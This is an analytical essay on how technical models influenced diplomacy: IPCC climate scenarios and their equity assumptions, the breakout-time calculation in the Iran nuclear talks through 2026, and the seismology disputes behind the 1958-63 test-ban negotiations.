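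Defenders of the models reply that experts who don't use a formal model still rely on one in their heads, and that it is better to write it down. They also propose running a model many times with different values to allow for uncertainty. Pindyck answers that we learn nothing from random draws from an arbitrary range. He would ask experts directly about catastrophes. In his example, they estimate a 20 per cent chance of losing a tenth of output, a 10 per cent chance of losing 30 per cent and a 5 per cent chance of losing half, for an expected loss of 7.5 per cent. But he concedes that converting this loss into today's money still requires a discount rate. His argument is therefore a better case for publishing results at several discount rates than for giving up models.

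The best-documented political use of these estimates is in domestic policy. An American government working group chose a discount rate of 3 per cent because, according to Pindyck, its members could all accept it, which gave a social cost of carbon of about $33 a tonne. UN negotiators have had less use for such a figure because they agreed on a temperature goal, not a carbon tax. Discounting is more likely to affect the talks through models that look for the cheapest path to a goal, where it influences how soon emissions fall.

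### Negative emissions

Suppose the world can emit another 800 billion tonnes of CO2 before it exceeds a temperature limit, and emits 40 billion a year. If emissions fall in a straight line, they must reach zero in 40 years (½ × 40 × 40 = 800). Now assume that people will later remove 400 billion tonnes from the air. The world can then emit 1,200 billion tonnes first and has 60 years to reach zero. After 20 years, emissions could still be about 27 billion tonnes a year instead of 20 billion. If the removal never happens, the world will have exceeded its budget by half.

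Discounting makes later removal look cheap. If removing a tonne in 50 years will cost $200, that counts as $100 today at a discount rate of 1.4 per cent and $17 at 5 per cent. If cutting a tonne today costs $50, the cheapest path is to cut now at the lower rate and remove later at the higher one. In the review *Advancing representations of equity and justice in climate mitigation futures*, Pachauri, Brutschin and colleagues (2026), who build the models or work closely with them, accept that high rates justify delay and greater reliance on removal. They call the choice of rate both technical and ethical.

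Anderson and Peters (2016), in *The trouble with negative emissions*, examined 76 IPCC scenarios that gave a likely chance of staying below 2°C. In many of them, the amount of CO2 removed from the air was comparable to the remaining carbon budget, which they put at 600 to 1,200 billion tonnes. Most of the removal came from growing plants, burning them for energy and burying the CO2. Growing the plants would typically take one to two times the area of India, and at the time only one large demonstration facility existed. They called reliance on removal "an unjust and high-stakes gamble", because poor communities that had emitted little would suffer most if it failed.

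Beck and Mahony trace how the IPCC's standard pathways came to include a huge expansion in burning plants for energy and storing the carbon. In 2007, experts met to choose a small set of pathways for climate research and disagreed about how low the lowest should go. Only one team had modelled the most ambitious candidate, which depended on this expansion, and even that team doubted its feasibility. Some scientists argued that leaving it out would itself be a political act, since nobody would then study that future. The pathway was included after a committee checked the logic and calculations and four teams reproduced the result. Beck and Mahony think technical soundness had by then replaced social plausibility as the main test.

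They then claim that the pathway significantly affected the negotiations because it made 2°C look achievable. This is plausible, but they infer it from the research literature and don't trace which delegations used the pathway, or when. They also report that policymakers, especially in the EU, had been asking for a very low pathway, so some of the demand for an ambitious goal came before the pathway itself. The Paris Agreement does call for a balance between emissions and removals in the second half of the century, but it doesn't specify how much removal there should be.

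Anderson and Peters complained that negative emissions were almost completely absent from policy discussions. If so, delegates cannot have bargained over them much. We would expect this whether the models' assumption of negative emissions was influencing the talks unnoticed or having no effect.

In *The promise of negative emissions*, Lackner (2016) replied that Anderson and Peters had "no evidence" that faith in carbon removal had delayed emissions cuts. According to Geoengineering Monitor, a website critical of such technologies, the reply compared removal to a life-preserver that should be thrown to a drowning person even if it might not work. Anderson and Peters answered that relying on removal was more like letting someone jump into a torrent and promising a rescue with equipment nobody had developed. Lackner's objection is correct as far as the evidence goes, but the warning about risk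 doesn't depend on whether faith in removal caused delays, because the carbon budget arithmetic holds whatever governments believed.

Modellers have since found ways to rely less on carbon removal. Many older scenarios limited only the temperature in 2100, which let warming overshoot before then. Pachauri and colleagues point out that limiting peak warming instead can reduce the need for removal, and they want modellers to set precautionary limits on how much removal they assume. But they also report wide agreement that the world now needs new removal technologies as well as deep cuts in emissions. Years of high emissions have used up much of the carbon budget, so a modeller who excludes removal today may find no path to 1.5°C.

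### Regional weights and least-cost rules

Many modellers apply one carbon price to the whole world, so that cuts happen wherever they are cheapest. Suppose it costs $20 to cut a tonne in a country where the average annual income is $5,000, and $60 in a country where it is $50,000. At a world price of $40, only the poorer country makes the cut. But $20 is 0.4 per cent of the average income there, while $60 is only 0.12 per cent in the richer country, so the cheaper cut is a greater sacrifice unless the richer country pays for it.

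In a model that maximises the world's total welfare, the best policy would include moving income from rich regions to poor ones until incomes were equal, because an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Modellers who want to study climate policy separately from redistribution prevent this with Negishi weights, which give more weight to the welfare of richer regions. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, someone on $50,000 gets ten times the weight of someone on $5,000. A dollar then counts equally everywhere, so transferring it between regions no longer raises the total.

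*Equity assessment of global mitigation pathways in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Kanitkar, Mythri and Jayaraman, 2024) analysed 556 scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C or 2°C and found that today's inequalities in income, energy use and emissions continued to 2050 in all of them. *Climate Justice and Equitable Futures* (Kanitkar and Jayaraman, 2025) partly attributes this to Negishi weights, which it says freeze income inequality at existing levels.

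"Freeze" is too strong, judging by their own figures. In the 1.5°C scenarios, average income between 2020 and 2050 rises from about $3,000 to $9,000 in the poorest region and from $55,000 to $72,000 in the richest. The ratio between the two falls from 18 to 8, although the gap in dollars widens from $52,000 to $63,000. Pachauri and colleagues add that income inequality falls about twice as fast in the most widely used storyline as it has in recent years.

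The critics have a stronger case on how the models divide emissions cuts between regions. In the two models that supplied the most scenarios, sub-Saharan Africa cuts its emissions fastest between 2020 and 2030, and North Americans still burn more fossil fuel per person in 2050 than people in any developing region. Kanitkar and Jayaraman also report that, in each of 12 model versions, developing countries account for 65 to 84 per cent of the carbon stored in land or captured from industry and power stations before the world reaches net zero.

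The modellers' main reply is that the scenarios show the cheapest way to meet a limit under stated assumptions, and leave open who should pay. Pachauri, Pelz and colleagues describe the IPCC's investment pathways as "agnostic" on that question, and calculate each region's fair share of the investment. A rich country could in principle finance a solar plant in Kenya instead of closing a gas plant at home. But the 2026 review puts the necessary transfers at between a few hundred billion dollars and trillions, and acknowledges that governments contest them. Without these transfers, poor countries still pay most of the cost of a pathway that is fair in theory.

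Modellers can also put fairness rules into the scenario, for example by setting a higher carbon price in rich regions. Kanitkar and Jayaraman constructed alternatives to the IPCC's median 1.5°C scenario in which developed countries cut faster and developing countries have more time. Total emissions from 2020 to 2050 barely change, at 487 or 488 billion tonnes instead of 486 billion. In a separate exercise that gave each country a fair share of the remaining budget, Germany had to reach net zero by 2039 even for a limit of 1.7°C. These results show that a temperature limit does not determine which countries must cut most, but they don't show whether German voters would accept the 2039 target.

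### Who builds the models

Two institutions produced 49 per cent of the 556 scenarios. The German model REMIND supplied 26 per cent, and MESSAGE, from IIASA in Austria, supplied 23 per cent. Most of the rest came from elsewhere in Europe, the United States and Japan. Brazil's COFFEE model, with 6 per cent, was the only one from a developing country.

IIASA also ran the database through which teams submitted scenarios to the IPCC. Kanitkar and Jayaraman see this as a potential conflict of interest. In the acid rain talks, IIASA had gained trust partly because institutions in both East and West funded it. That funding did little to reassure critics in India, whose dispute is between the global North and South.

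The IPCC's selection rules narrowed the field further. Teams submitted 2,425 scenarios, and the IPCC based its analysis on 1,202. To qualify, a scenario had to be based on a model, extend to 2100, and cover at least energy and land use. Kanitkar and Jayaraman point out that these rules would exclude a scenario that shared out the carbon budget fairly but stopped in 2050. *Imagining the corridor of climate mitigation* makes the related argument that the IPCC's consensus on a limited set of pathways narrowed debate to futures that looked technically feasible and cost-efficient.

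It is less clear that a team's location biases its results. The Brazilian model puts 65 per cent of carbon storage in developing countries, the lowest share of the 12 versions, but some German and Japanese versions are only a few points higher. The teams' shared least-cost method probably matters more than their location. Modellers recruited in Delhi or Nairobi might change the results mainly by setting the models different tasks. Pachauri and colleagues say that most of them work at well-resourced institutions in the Global North and acknowledge that this shapes their blind spots.

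### What reached the negotiating texts

One number clearly passed from the models into the talks. In April 2022 the IPCC reported that emissions fall by 43 per cent by 2030 in modelled pathways that limit warming to 1.5°C. This was the median of 97 scenarios, most of which had cuts of between 34 and 60 per cent. The IPCC warned that its scenarios were neither predictions nor forecasts, and that most made no explicit assumptions about global equity. That November, at the Sharm el-Sheikh summit, governments wrote that the 1.5°C limit "requires" the cut. Kanitkar and Jayaraman found that the decisions of the 2021 Glasgow and 2023 Dubai summits also presented projections as requirements.

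Scenarios therefore influenced the wording of three agreements, but the agreements left out the scenarios' conditions. The word "requires" had a weak basis, because the figure was a median of the scenarios that teams happened to submit, and another set could have given a different figure. But all three gave a total for the world and did not adopt the models' division of cuts between regions. Governments still chose their own pledges, and the ones they made in the year after Glasgow hardly reduced projected emissions.

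By the time the first global stocktake, the Paris Agreement's five-yearly review of progress, concluded in Dubai, developing countries had taken up the equity objection. India complained in March 2023 that the IPCC's latest synthesis report neglected equity in sharing the burden, according to Q8India's *India pushes for equity at crucial climate meeting* (2023). Jayaraman and Kanitkar presented their criticism in a poster for the stocktake's third technical dialogue, *No Equity in the IPCC AR6 Global Modelled Scenarios*. In its *Intervention for the Closing Plenary of the Technical Dialogue 1.3*, India told the same meeting that global targets needed transparent assumptions about fair access to energy and income, and that the IPCC's scenarios did not meet this requirement. The researchers may have influenced India's position, or given detailed support to one it already held.

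Governments have also been selective about which results they question. *Elements for the Consideration of Outputs Component of the Global Stocktake* (2023), which Saudi Arabia submitted for the Like-Minded Developing Countries (LMDC), quotes the IPCC's caveat about equity at length and warns against cherry-picking the science. It then cites an older IPCC range, emission cuts of 25 to 40 per cent by 2020, as something developed countries "must" have achieved. The group treated one IPCC figure as conditional and another as an obligation, depending on who would have to act, as a politics-first writer would have predicted.

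The EU's scientific advisers used the scenarios more carefully. They assessed a range of scenarios for feasibility and international fairness, and recommended that the EU cut its net emissions by 90 to 95 per cent from 1990 levels by 2040. Pachauri and colleagues report that this target was stricter than the median scenario because the advisers took account of Europe's large past emissions. Users who know about a bias can evidently correct for it, at least when they are willing to ask more of their own side.

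By June 2026 negotiators were arguing about the assumptions directly. Chatterjee (2026) described the dispute in *Controversy over ‘Science and Equity’ at Bonn Climate Talks*, written for Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries. India, Kenya and the Arab Group wanted the text to warn that large-scale carbon removal could threaten food supplies by taking up land, and to acknowledge gaps in research on equity. The small island states and the least developed countries, backed by the EU and Britain, asked for scenarios that would keep any overshoot of 1.5°C small and short. The final text mentioned neither equity nor carbon removal. Poor countries were on both sides, since some had more to fear from losing farmland and others from rising seas.

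The IPCC's seventh assessment could include fairer scenarios, but governments have not agreed on when it should appear. Climate Analytics (2025), a climate research institute, reported in March 2025 that India, Saudi Arabia and China were leading the opposition to a timetable that most governments supported. In November it warned that the report on cutting emissions might come too late for the second stocktake in 2028. Such a delay could leave negotiators relying on the scenarios that India has criticised for years.

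There is good evidence that the scenarios are biased, because their usual settings favour later action and place many of the emissions cuts where people are poorest. There is also good evidence that governments turned a conditional median into a requirement. But none of the critics identifies a country that changed its pledge because of a discount rate, an assumed carbon removal or a regional weight. The countries that expected to lose from these assumptions found and contested them, but India's objections in 2023 came after two summit decisions had used the results, and a third decision still used them.

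## Can a calculated measure hold a deal together? Breakout time and Iran

Critics of the climate scenarios had to search databases for the assumptions, often after governments had used the results. In the Iran nuclear talks of 2013 to 2015, newspapers argued over the most important calculation before negotiators reached the final agreement. It gave a single figure, breakout time, which is how long a state would need to make enough material for one nuclear weapon. The American government wanted a breakout time of at least a year and based its demands about uranium on that aim.

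Iran reached an interim deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China in November 2013 and a final one, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, in July 2015. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions.

The interim deal's text, which the Arms Control Association quotes, had used a different standard, calling for a uranium enrichment programme "consistent with practical needs". That standard depends on how much fuel a country's reactors need, so a government with ambitious reactor plans could use it to justify a very large programme. Breakout time measures how quickly the same equipment could make bomb material, which was the Americans' main worry.

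### How the calculation works

Centrifuges enrich uranium, which means increasing the share of it that can fuel a reactor or, at much higher levels, a bomb. Breakout time is roughly the enrichment work remaining divided by the speed of that work. The speed depends on the number and quality of the centrifuges, and the work remaining depends on how much enriched uranium the country already has and how highly enriched it is.

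Suppose one bomb's worth of material takes 120 units of work and a country's centrifuges do 10 units a month. Starting from nothing, the country needs 12 months. If it already has a stock that represents half the work, it needs six. It could return to 12 months by giving up the stock or by switching off half its centrifuges, so negotiators could trade one limit against the other. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* calculates that, with the stock fixed at the agreed limit, Iran would need about 13 times the permitted capacity to cut its breakout time from a year to four weeks.

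Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) reports that American negotiators had instructions to secure a one-year breakout time that would last at least ten years. The table shows the limits meant to achieve this.

| | Before the deal | 2015 limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges | About 19,000 | 5,060 enriching uranium | 10 years |
| Enriched uranium | Almost 12,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
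| Highest enrichment level | Nearly 20% | 3.67% | 15 years |
| American estimate of breakout time | 2–3 months | At least 12 months | At least 10 years |

The estimate of Iran's breakout time before the deal was rough. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) gives two to three months as the figure before the interim deal. Under that deal, Iran diluted or converted its 20 per cent uranium, which lengthened its breakout time. Yet *Secretary of Energy Ernest Moniz's Testimony Before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee* (2015) still gives two to three months as the "current" figure, a year and a half after the interim deal took effect.

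### What the laboratories did

Ernest Moniz, the nuclear physicist who ran the US Department of Energy and its national laboratories, listed nine laboratories and sites that had supported the negotiators. NDTV's *In Atomic Labs Across US, a Race To Stop Iran* (2015), a reprinted New York Times report, describes some of their work. Oak Ridge in Tennessee had a secret replica of Iran's enrichment facilities, with real centrifuges, that helped scientists estimate how fast Iran could move in practice. Late in 2014, negotiators asked Lawrence Livermore in California whether a plan that left more than 6,000 centrifuges spinning would still keep Iran a year from a bomb's worth of material, and the laboratory said it would. Answers were sometimes due within hours. The laboratories checked one another's calculations, and Los Alamos was reportedly happy to find mistakes made elsewhere.

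Their calculations probably affected what the United States would accept. According to FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), a critical essay, the Obama administration first proposed a limit of 1,500 centrifuges. The final limit was more than three times that. Cutting the stock of enriched uranium helped offset the extra centrifuges, so the administration could concede on the centrifuge count, which Iranians cared about, and still say it had achieved its aim of a one-year breakout time.

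The World's *The Iran nuclear deal wouldn't have been possible without computer models* (2015) claims more in its title than its evidence supports. It relies on an interview with Moniz, who explained how the number of centrifuges, the stockpile and the enrichment level all "go into a calculation" that gives a breakout time of one year. This shows where the limits came from, but not that the two sides would have failed to agree on other limits without the models. A model also couldn't determine whether Iran should be a year from a bomb rather than nine months or two years, since that depends on how long governments need to notice a violation and agree on what to do.

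### How much of the arithmetic the two sides shared

By early 2015 the talks were stuck on technical questions. Iran sent Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of its atomic energy organisation, who had earned his doctorate at MIT when Moniz was a young physicist there. Salehi says he agreed to go on condition that Moniz came too. The New York Times' *No. 2 Negotiators in Iran Talks Argue Physics Behind Politics* (2015) reports that the two men negotiated alone for more than 20 hours in five weeks and spent much of their time on the output of centrifuges, which every breakout estimate depends on.

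Moniz later described this as scientists finding common ground in a shared technical language, according to *Science and Diplomacy for Solving Humanity's Big Issues* in the Journal of Middle Eastern Politics & Policy. Salehi described more disagreement in an August 2015 interview translated by MEMRI. He said an American expert told him that the American side did not accept "the basic assumption" of the Iranian calculations, but would not reveal its own assumption because that would expose secrets. The meeting stalled. By his account, Salehi then asked Moniz to name one place that enriched uranium the way the United States was demanding, and Moniz conceded the point after a break.

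Salehi had reason to exaggerate his own role, and MEMRI thinks Iranian officials were competing for credit at the time. But if he is right about the secrecy, the two sides agreed on limits without agreeing on the calculation behind them. Iran only had to find 5,060 centrifuges acceptable, whether or not it believed the one-year figure.

The central calculation fits poorly with the joint-construction view, because one side built it and kept part of it secret. The view fits better with the redesign of the reactor at Arak, which could have produced plutonium, the other main bomb material. Iranians proposed a new design, Argonne National Laboratory refined it, and Iran accepted the result.

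The evidence from the signing favours the model-builders to a degree, since the calculation helped two governments that already wanted a deal to agree on its terms. It let the American government move a long way from its opening number, and it gave Moniz something to defend in Congress. One official told The New York Times that the same assurance "wouldn't mean much" coming from John Kerry, the secretary of state. But the main political choices came earlier. By Salehi's account, Iran's supreme leader had approved secret talks with the Americans, and in 2013 the Sultan of Oman wrote that the United States would recognise Iranian enrichment.

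### What the measure left out

Supporters and critics mostly agreed on the arithmetic. In the Belfer Center's *Misleading Spin Centrifuges*, the political scientist Alan Kuperman accepted that Obama's assumptions gave a breakout time of about a year. He thought it was too optimistic to assume that Iran would use only about 5,000 centrifuges, start with no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, and need the standard amount of bomb material that inspectors use in their planning.

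Kuperman found it laughable that a country racing for a bomb would leave thousands of spare centrifuges in storage. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* agreed that Iran would use them, but replied that the administration had accounted for the considerable time needed to install and balance them. The Washington Institute used Salehi's public figures for the performance of Iran's basic centrifuges and got a lower estimate, with a breakout time under the deal that could be seven or eight months. Salehi may have been exaggerating for an Iranian audience, but the American figure depended on a measure of centrifuge performance that outsiders could dispute.

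Secret sites were a more serious omission, because a calculation based on declared equipment cannot cover them. Another Washington Institute analysis describes a "sneak-out", in which Iran would enrich uranium partway at a known plant and finish at a hidden one. Moniz answered that international inspectors would monitor the whole supply chain, from uranium to the manufacture of centrifuges, and that a new procedure would settle disputes over access to suspicious sites within 24 days. He pointed out that inspectors had found traces of nuclear work at a site in Tehran in 2003, after Iran had delayed them for six months and tried to clean up. This is a good answer as long as inspectors have access.

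Breakout time left out the time needed to build a weapon, which made Iran look closer to a bomb than it was. The Arms Control Association reports that former American officials put this work at about a year, and that a leaked Israeli assessment in 2020 put it at about two. It also points out that a single untested bomb would have been of little use to Iran. Building several would have taken more material, and so more time.

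The critics' best objection was probably that the deal's limits would expire. Limits on centrifuges would ease after ten years, and Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* expected breakout time to fall after that. According to Harvard Gazette's *Faith still strong in Iran nuclear deal* (2016), Moniz called the length of the limits the "only critique worth discussing" and agreed that 25 years would have been better than 15. The headline figure of one year made this easy to overlook because it applied only to the first decade.

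These assumptions influenced the terms, as the hidden-assumptions view predicts. But opponents had found and published most of them before the final agreement, perhaps because the US government was using the figure to win over a hostile Congress.

### How the deal collapsed

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors monitored the deal, had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Trump objected that the limits would expire, and that the deal did nothing about Iran's missiles or its conduct in the region. In January 2019 his director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, still put breakout time at about a year, which was the deal's target.

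This is strong evidence for the politics-first view. The limits on centrifuges had more than seven years left, so a government worried mainly about their expiry could have kept them while seeking an extension. Trump's defenders could answer that sanctions gave him a better chance of a longer deal, but that is a judgement about bargaining power, and estimates of centrifuge output can't settle it.

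Everyone could also measure what Iran had given up, but Iran had no comparable figure for whether it was getting the economic benefits it expected. When American sanctions returned, the remaining parties could not make up the loss. From May 2019 Iran gradually exceeded the agreement's limits, telling the IAEA in advance. By June 2020 estimates of its breakout time had fallen to between three and six months. The Arms Control Association interprets these steps as pressure for sanctions relief, and notes that the State Department saw no sign that Iran had decided to build a weapon. Breakout time measures what a country could do, so it can shrink quickly without any change in the country's intentions.

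In July 2024 Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, put Iran's breakout time at one or two weeks. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined in. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, justified the attack by saying that Iran could produce a weapon within a year or even a few months. The Arms Control Association had warned in 2020 that a focus on breakout could be used to justify a strike, because it suggests that others must act before Iran has the material for a weapon. UN sanctions returned in September 2025, after Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of breaking the agreement.

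### After the inspectors lost access

The bombing destroyed or badly damaged much of Iran's enrichment equipment, but it also cut off the information needed to estimate breakout time, so any precise figure today relies on guesses for several inputs. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites or verified Iran's near-weapons-grade uranium since the bombing. The IAEA puts that stock at 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent, which its director has said could be enough for up to ten bombs. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the 2025 attack began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

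The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In early June, while Washington and Tehran were discussing terms to end the war, Trump's envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner went to Oak Ridge to consult technical experts who might support new nuclear talks (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). According to Ynet's *US-Iran talks narrowed to four nuclear issues before attacks* (2026), the talks had narrowed to enrichment limits, the uranium stock, the dismantling of key sites and snap inspections. The first two were inputs to the 2015 breakout calculation, while the other two concern equipment Iran might restart and activity it might hide.

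The two presidents signed a memorandum on 17 June. The Arms Control Association (2026) reports in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* that Iran agreed to settle the future of its enriched uranium, at minimum by diluting it under IAEA supervision, but that the memorandum left enrichment itself to a later agreement. Fighting resumed within two weeks. By November diplomacy had stalled and both sides were threatening escalation (Arms Control Association, *U.S., Iran Threaten Escalation as Diplomacy Stalls*, 2026). Iran told the IAEA that month that it would not discuss resuming inspections while Trump was threatening to bomb its nuclear facilities. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

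## Did weak seismology prevent a full test ban? 1958 to 1963

Between 1958 and 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. The main stated reason they failed was that they could not agree how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit the sites of suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union. The number of visits needed depended on how many earthquakes seismologists might mistake for bombs, and American officials relied on an estimate of that number that turned out to be far too high.

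### How seismologists tell an explosion from an earthquake

Other countries can detect a nuclear test in the air or the ocean from its sound, radio signals or radioactive debris. A deep underground test may release no debris, so they have to look for its seismic waves. The fastest are P-waves, which travel through the Earth's interior as sound travels through air. S-waves are slower and shake the rock from side to side. Surface waves spread along the ground.

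Once analysts have located the source of the waves, they must decide whether it was an earthquake or an explosion. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports that in 1958 experts accepted only one test, called first motion. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the first P-wave should move the ground up at every distant station. In an earthquake, rock slides along a fault, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so at some stations the ground first moves down. One clear downward movement would therefore rule out an explosion. But the ground is never quite still, and this background noise often hides the start of a weak P-wave.

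Seismologists found in the 1960s that comparing P-waves with surface waves worked much better. When an earthquake and an explosion produce equally strong P-waves, the earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times as large. By 1971 researchers had shown that this worked in Nevada for events below magnitude 4, but the method came too late to help the negotiators.

### The Conference of Experts

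Khrushchev at first refused to send scientists to discuss monitoring, saying that a test ban was a political matter. Eisenhower wanted technical talks first and called such studies "necessary preliminaries" to carrying out political decisions. Soviet officials took this to mean that a treaty would follow, but American officials thought the scientists would find out whether one was feasible. When the Conference of Experts opened in Geneva on 1 July 1958, the Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, while the US State Department had sent only three fairly junior observers.

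The experts had data from just one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier, conducted the previous September. Even these data were hard to interpret. The US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that the farthest instruments to detect the test were 250 miles (about 400 kilometres) away, then raised the distance to 3,700 kilometres because of a recording from Alaska. But that recording also showed many other signals of similar size on the same day. About ten earthquakes a day around the world produce waves comparable to Rainier's.

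The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts, spaced to detect the sound of atmospheric tests, and wanted existing seismic stations to cover underground tests. Western scientists objected that a government could make an explosion look like an earthquake by switching a few wires at its own stations. Two American physicists calculated that the world would need about 650 posts to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more, if each identification required a clear first motion at five stations. The British proposed 160 to 170 posts, which would identify the same share of events of five kilotons or more. The delegations agreed to recommend a system based on the British design.

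An account by Scoville, a CIA official, suggests that technical arguments moved the Soviet side. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, he writes that three Western scientists worked overnight on more than 200 observations of past tests and showed that Soviet estimates of the range of sound detection were much too optimistic. The Soviet delegation accepted the Western figures with minor changes. It later agreed to 15 to 20 posts on Soviet soil, each with at least 30 staff, and to the principle of inspecting suspicious sites. It had also pressed for a system sensitive enough to detect one-kiloton tests, which Scoville thought a government planning to cheat would not have done. He had no obvious motive to flatter the Soviet delegates, so his account is good evidence for the model-builders' view, although the delegates had not yet had to sign a treaty.

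The experts' system would fail to identify between 20 and 100 events a year of five kilotons or more, and the experts did not settle who would decide whether to inspect these events. Western governments wanted every unidentified event to lead to an inspection. The Soviet government wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

### How new data undid the agreement

Formal negotiations began on 31 October 1958. Further underground tests by the United States in Nevada that month had produced seismic signals only about 60 per cent as strong as scientists had expected from the Rainier data. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, a group of seismologists convened by the Air Force concluded that what the experts had written about 5-kiloton events applied "more nearly to about 20 KT". James Fisk, who had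 led the American scientists in Geneva, warned that further tests could raise or lower the estimate, but the officials agreed that they had to reopen the question.

The American delegation presented the new findings on 5 January 1959. Soviet delegates refused to consider them, complaining that the instruments were not the kind the experts had specified. This objection was weak, but their later ones were better. Fewer than 30 of the stations that recorded the two most useful tests could measure magnitude properly. The Americans had also averaged in readings from 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres away, where a layer of slower rock in the Earth's upper mantle weakens the waves. Those readings lowered the magnitude assigned to the tests, so more earthquakes looked equivalent to them.

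Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton explosion, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. By the early 1970s it was clear that the number in those two countries was about zero. Richards and Zavales trace the mistake to several separate estimates.

| | Romney, 1959 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
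| Earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more | About 20,000 | About 7,500 |
| Smallest magnitude a dense world network could reliably detect | 4 to 4.5 | 3 to 3.5 |
| Yield of a test that registers magnitude 4.75 | About 19 kt | About 10 kt in Nevada, 2.5 kt at the main Soviet site |

These errors multiplied. Romney's formula, m = 3.9 + ⅔ log₁₀ Y, gives a magnitude m of about 4.4 for a test with a yield Y of 5 kilotons. At the main Soviet site, the actual magnitude would be about 5.0. Earthquakes become roughly ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude, so by Romney's figures about 8,600 earthquakes a year worldwide are at least as strong as such a test, compared with about 800 by the later figures. Seismologists eventually found that they could rule out 90 per cent of events above magnitude 4.5 because they were more than 30 kilometres deep or more than 25 kilometres out to sea. That would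 leave about 80, which they could check by comparing surface waves with P-waves.

Romney could not have used a method that nobody had yet established, but the error in the earthquake count is harder to excuse. The Americans extrapolated their estimates for the Soviet Union from records made in 1932 and 1936. Newer data cut the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4 from 600 a year to 170. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, report that even Air Force scientists had begun to doubt their numbers, but the work was so secret that the error went undiscovered for several years. Soviet scientists had been right to challenge the figures. If both sides had counted the earthquakes together, as the joint-construction writers would recommend, they would probably have found the mistake much sooner.

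American scientists also presented a theory that a country could muffle the seismic signal from an underground test. The Soviet side was outraged and asked why anyone serious about an agreement would spend money working out how to evade it.

### The argument over inspections

In February 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests only above magnitude 4.75, which it thought corresponded to about 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted this threshold the following month, on condition that nobody carried out smaller tests while the two countries did joint research on detection. Eisenhower agreed in principle to a temporary halt. The leaders planned to settle its length and the number of inspections at a summit in Paris in May, but the summit collapsed after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane.

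The negotiators then spent three years discussing the number of inspections. The table shows how many inspections a year on Soviet territory each side would accept.

| | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | About 20 | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| August 1962 | Fewer than before, number unstated | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Early 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
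| July 1963 | Limited treaty instead | None |

The American figure of 20 inspections came from a rule to inspect a fixed share of the unidentified events above the threshold. Accounts differ on whether that share was 20 or 30 per cent, so officials must have expected between 67 and 100 such events a year. By August 1962 new research had cut the estimate to between 10 and 15. Under the original rule, the United States would then have needed only two to five inspections, and the Soviet Union had once offered three.

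American officials had a reasonable answer to this. Their 1962 draft banned underground tests of every size, so they now had to worry about smaller events, which are more common and harder to identify. But some of their demands had little technical basis. In early 1963 the Americans wanted seven unmanned seismic stations in the Soviet Union, and the Soviets would allow three. Wiesner told Kennedy in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology* that the United States could accept three, or even none, and lose almost nothing in deterrence.

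Inspections were not very reliable either. Scoville pointed out that a team might find no radioactivity at the surface. It would have to look for signs such as recently used mine shafts, and might need to drill hundreds of feet to prove that a test had occurred.

Five inspections a year looked like the obvious compromise. The National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans* suggests that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev felt politically secure enough to propose it. But according to Burr and Montford, Kennedy had authorised his chief arms control official to settle at five, and the Soviet negotiators would not discuss any number above three. Khrushchev thought he had already made the necessary concession, because he believed an American negotiator had said two to four inspections would be enough, though the negotiator denied saying so.

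Khrushchev also thought the inspectors would be spies. His fear had some basis, since Eisenhower had seen inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position". If this was his real reason for resisting inspections, even three visits a year may have been more than he wanted, regardless of the seismological evidence.

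On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections and said he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. He had rejected a similar proposal the year before. Talks began in Moscow on 15 July and took ten days. The treaty needed no inspections because it did not cover underground tests. Jacobson and Stein (1966) describe it in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* as the first important formal arms agreement between the rival Cold War blocs.

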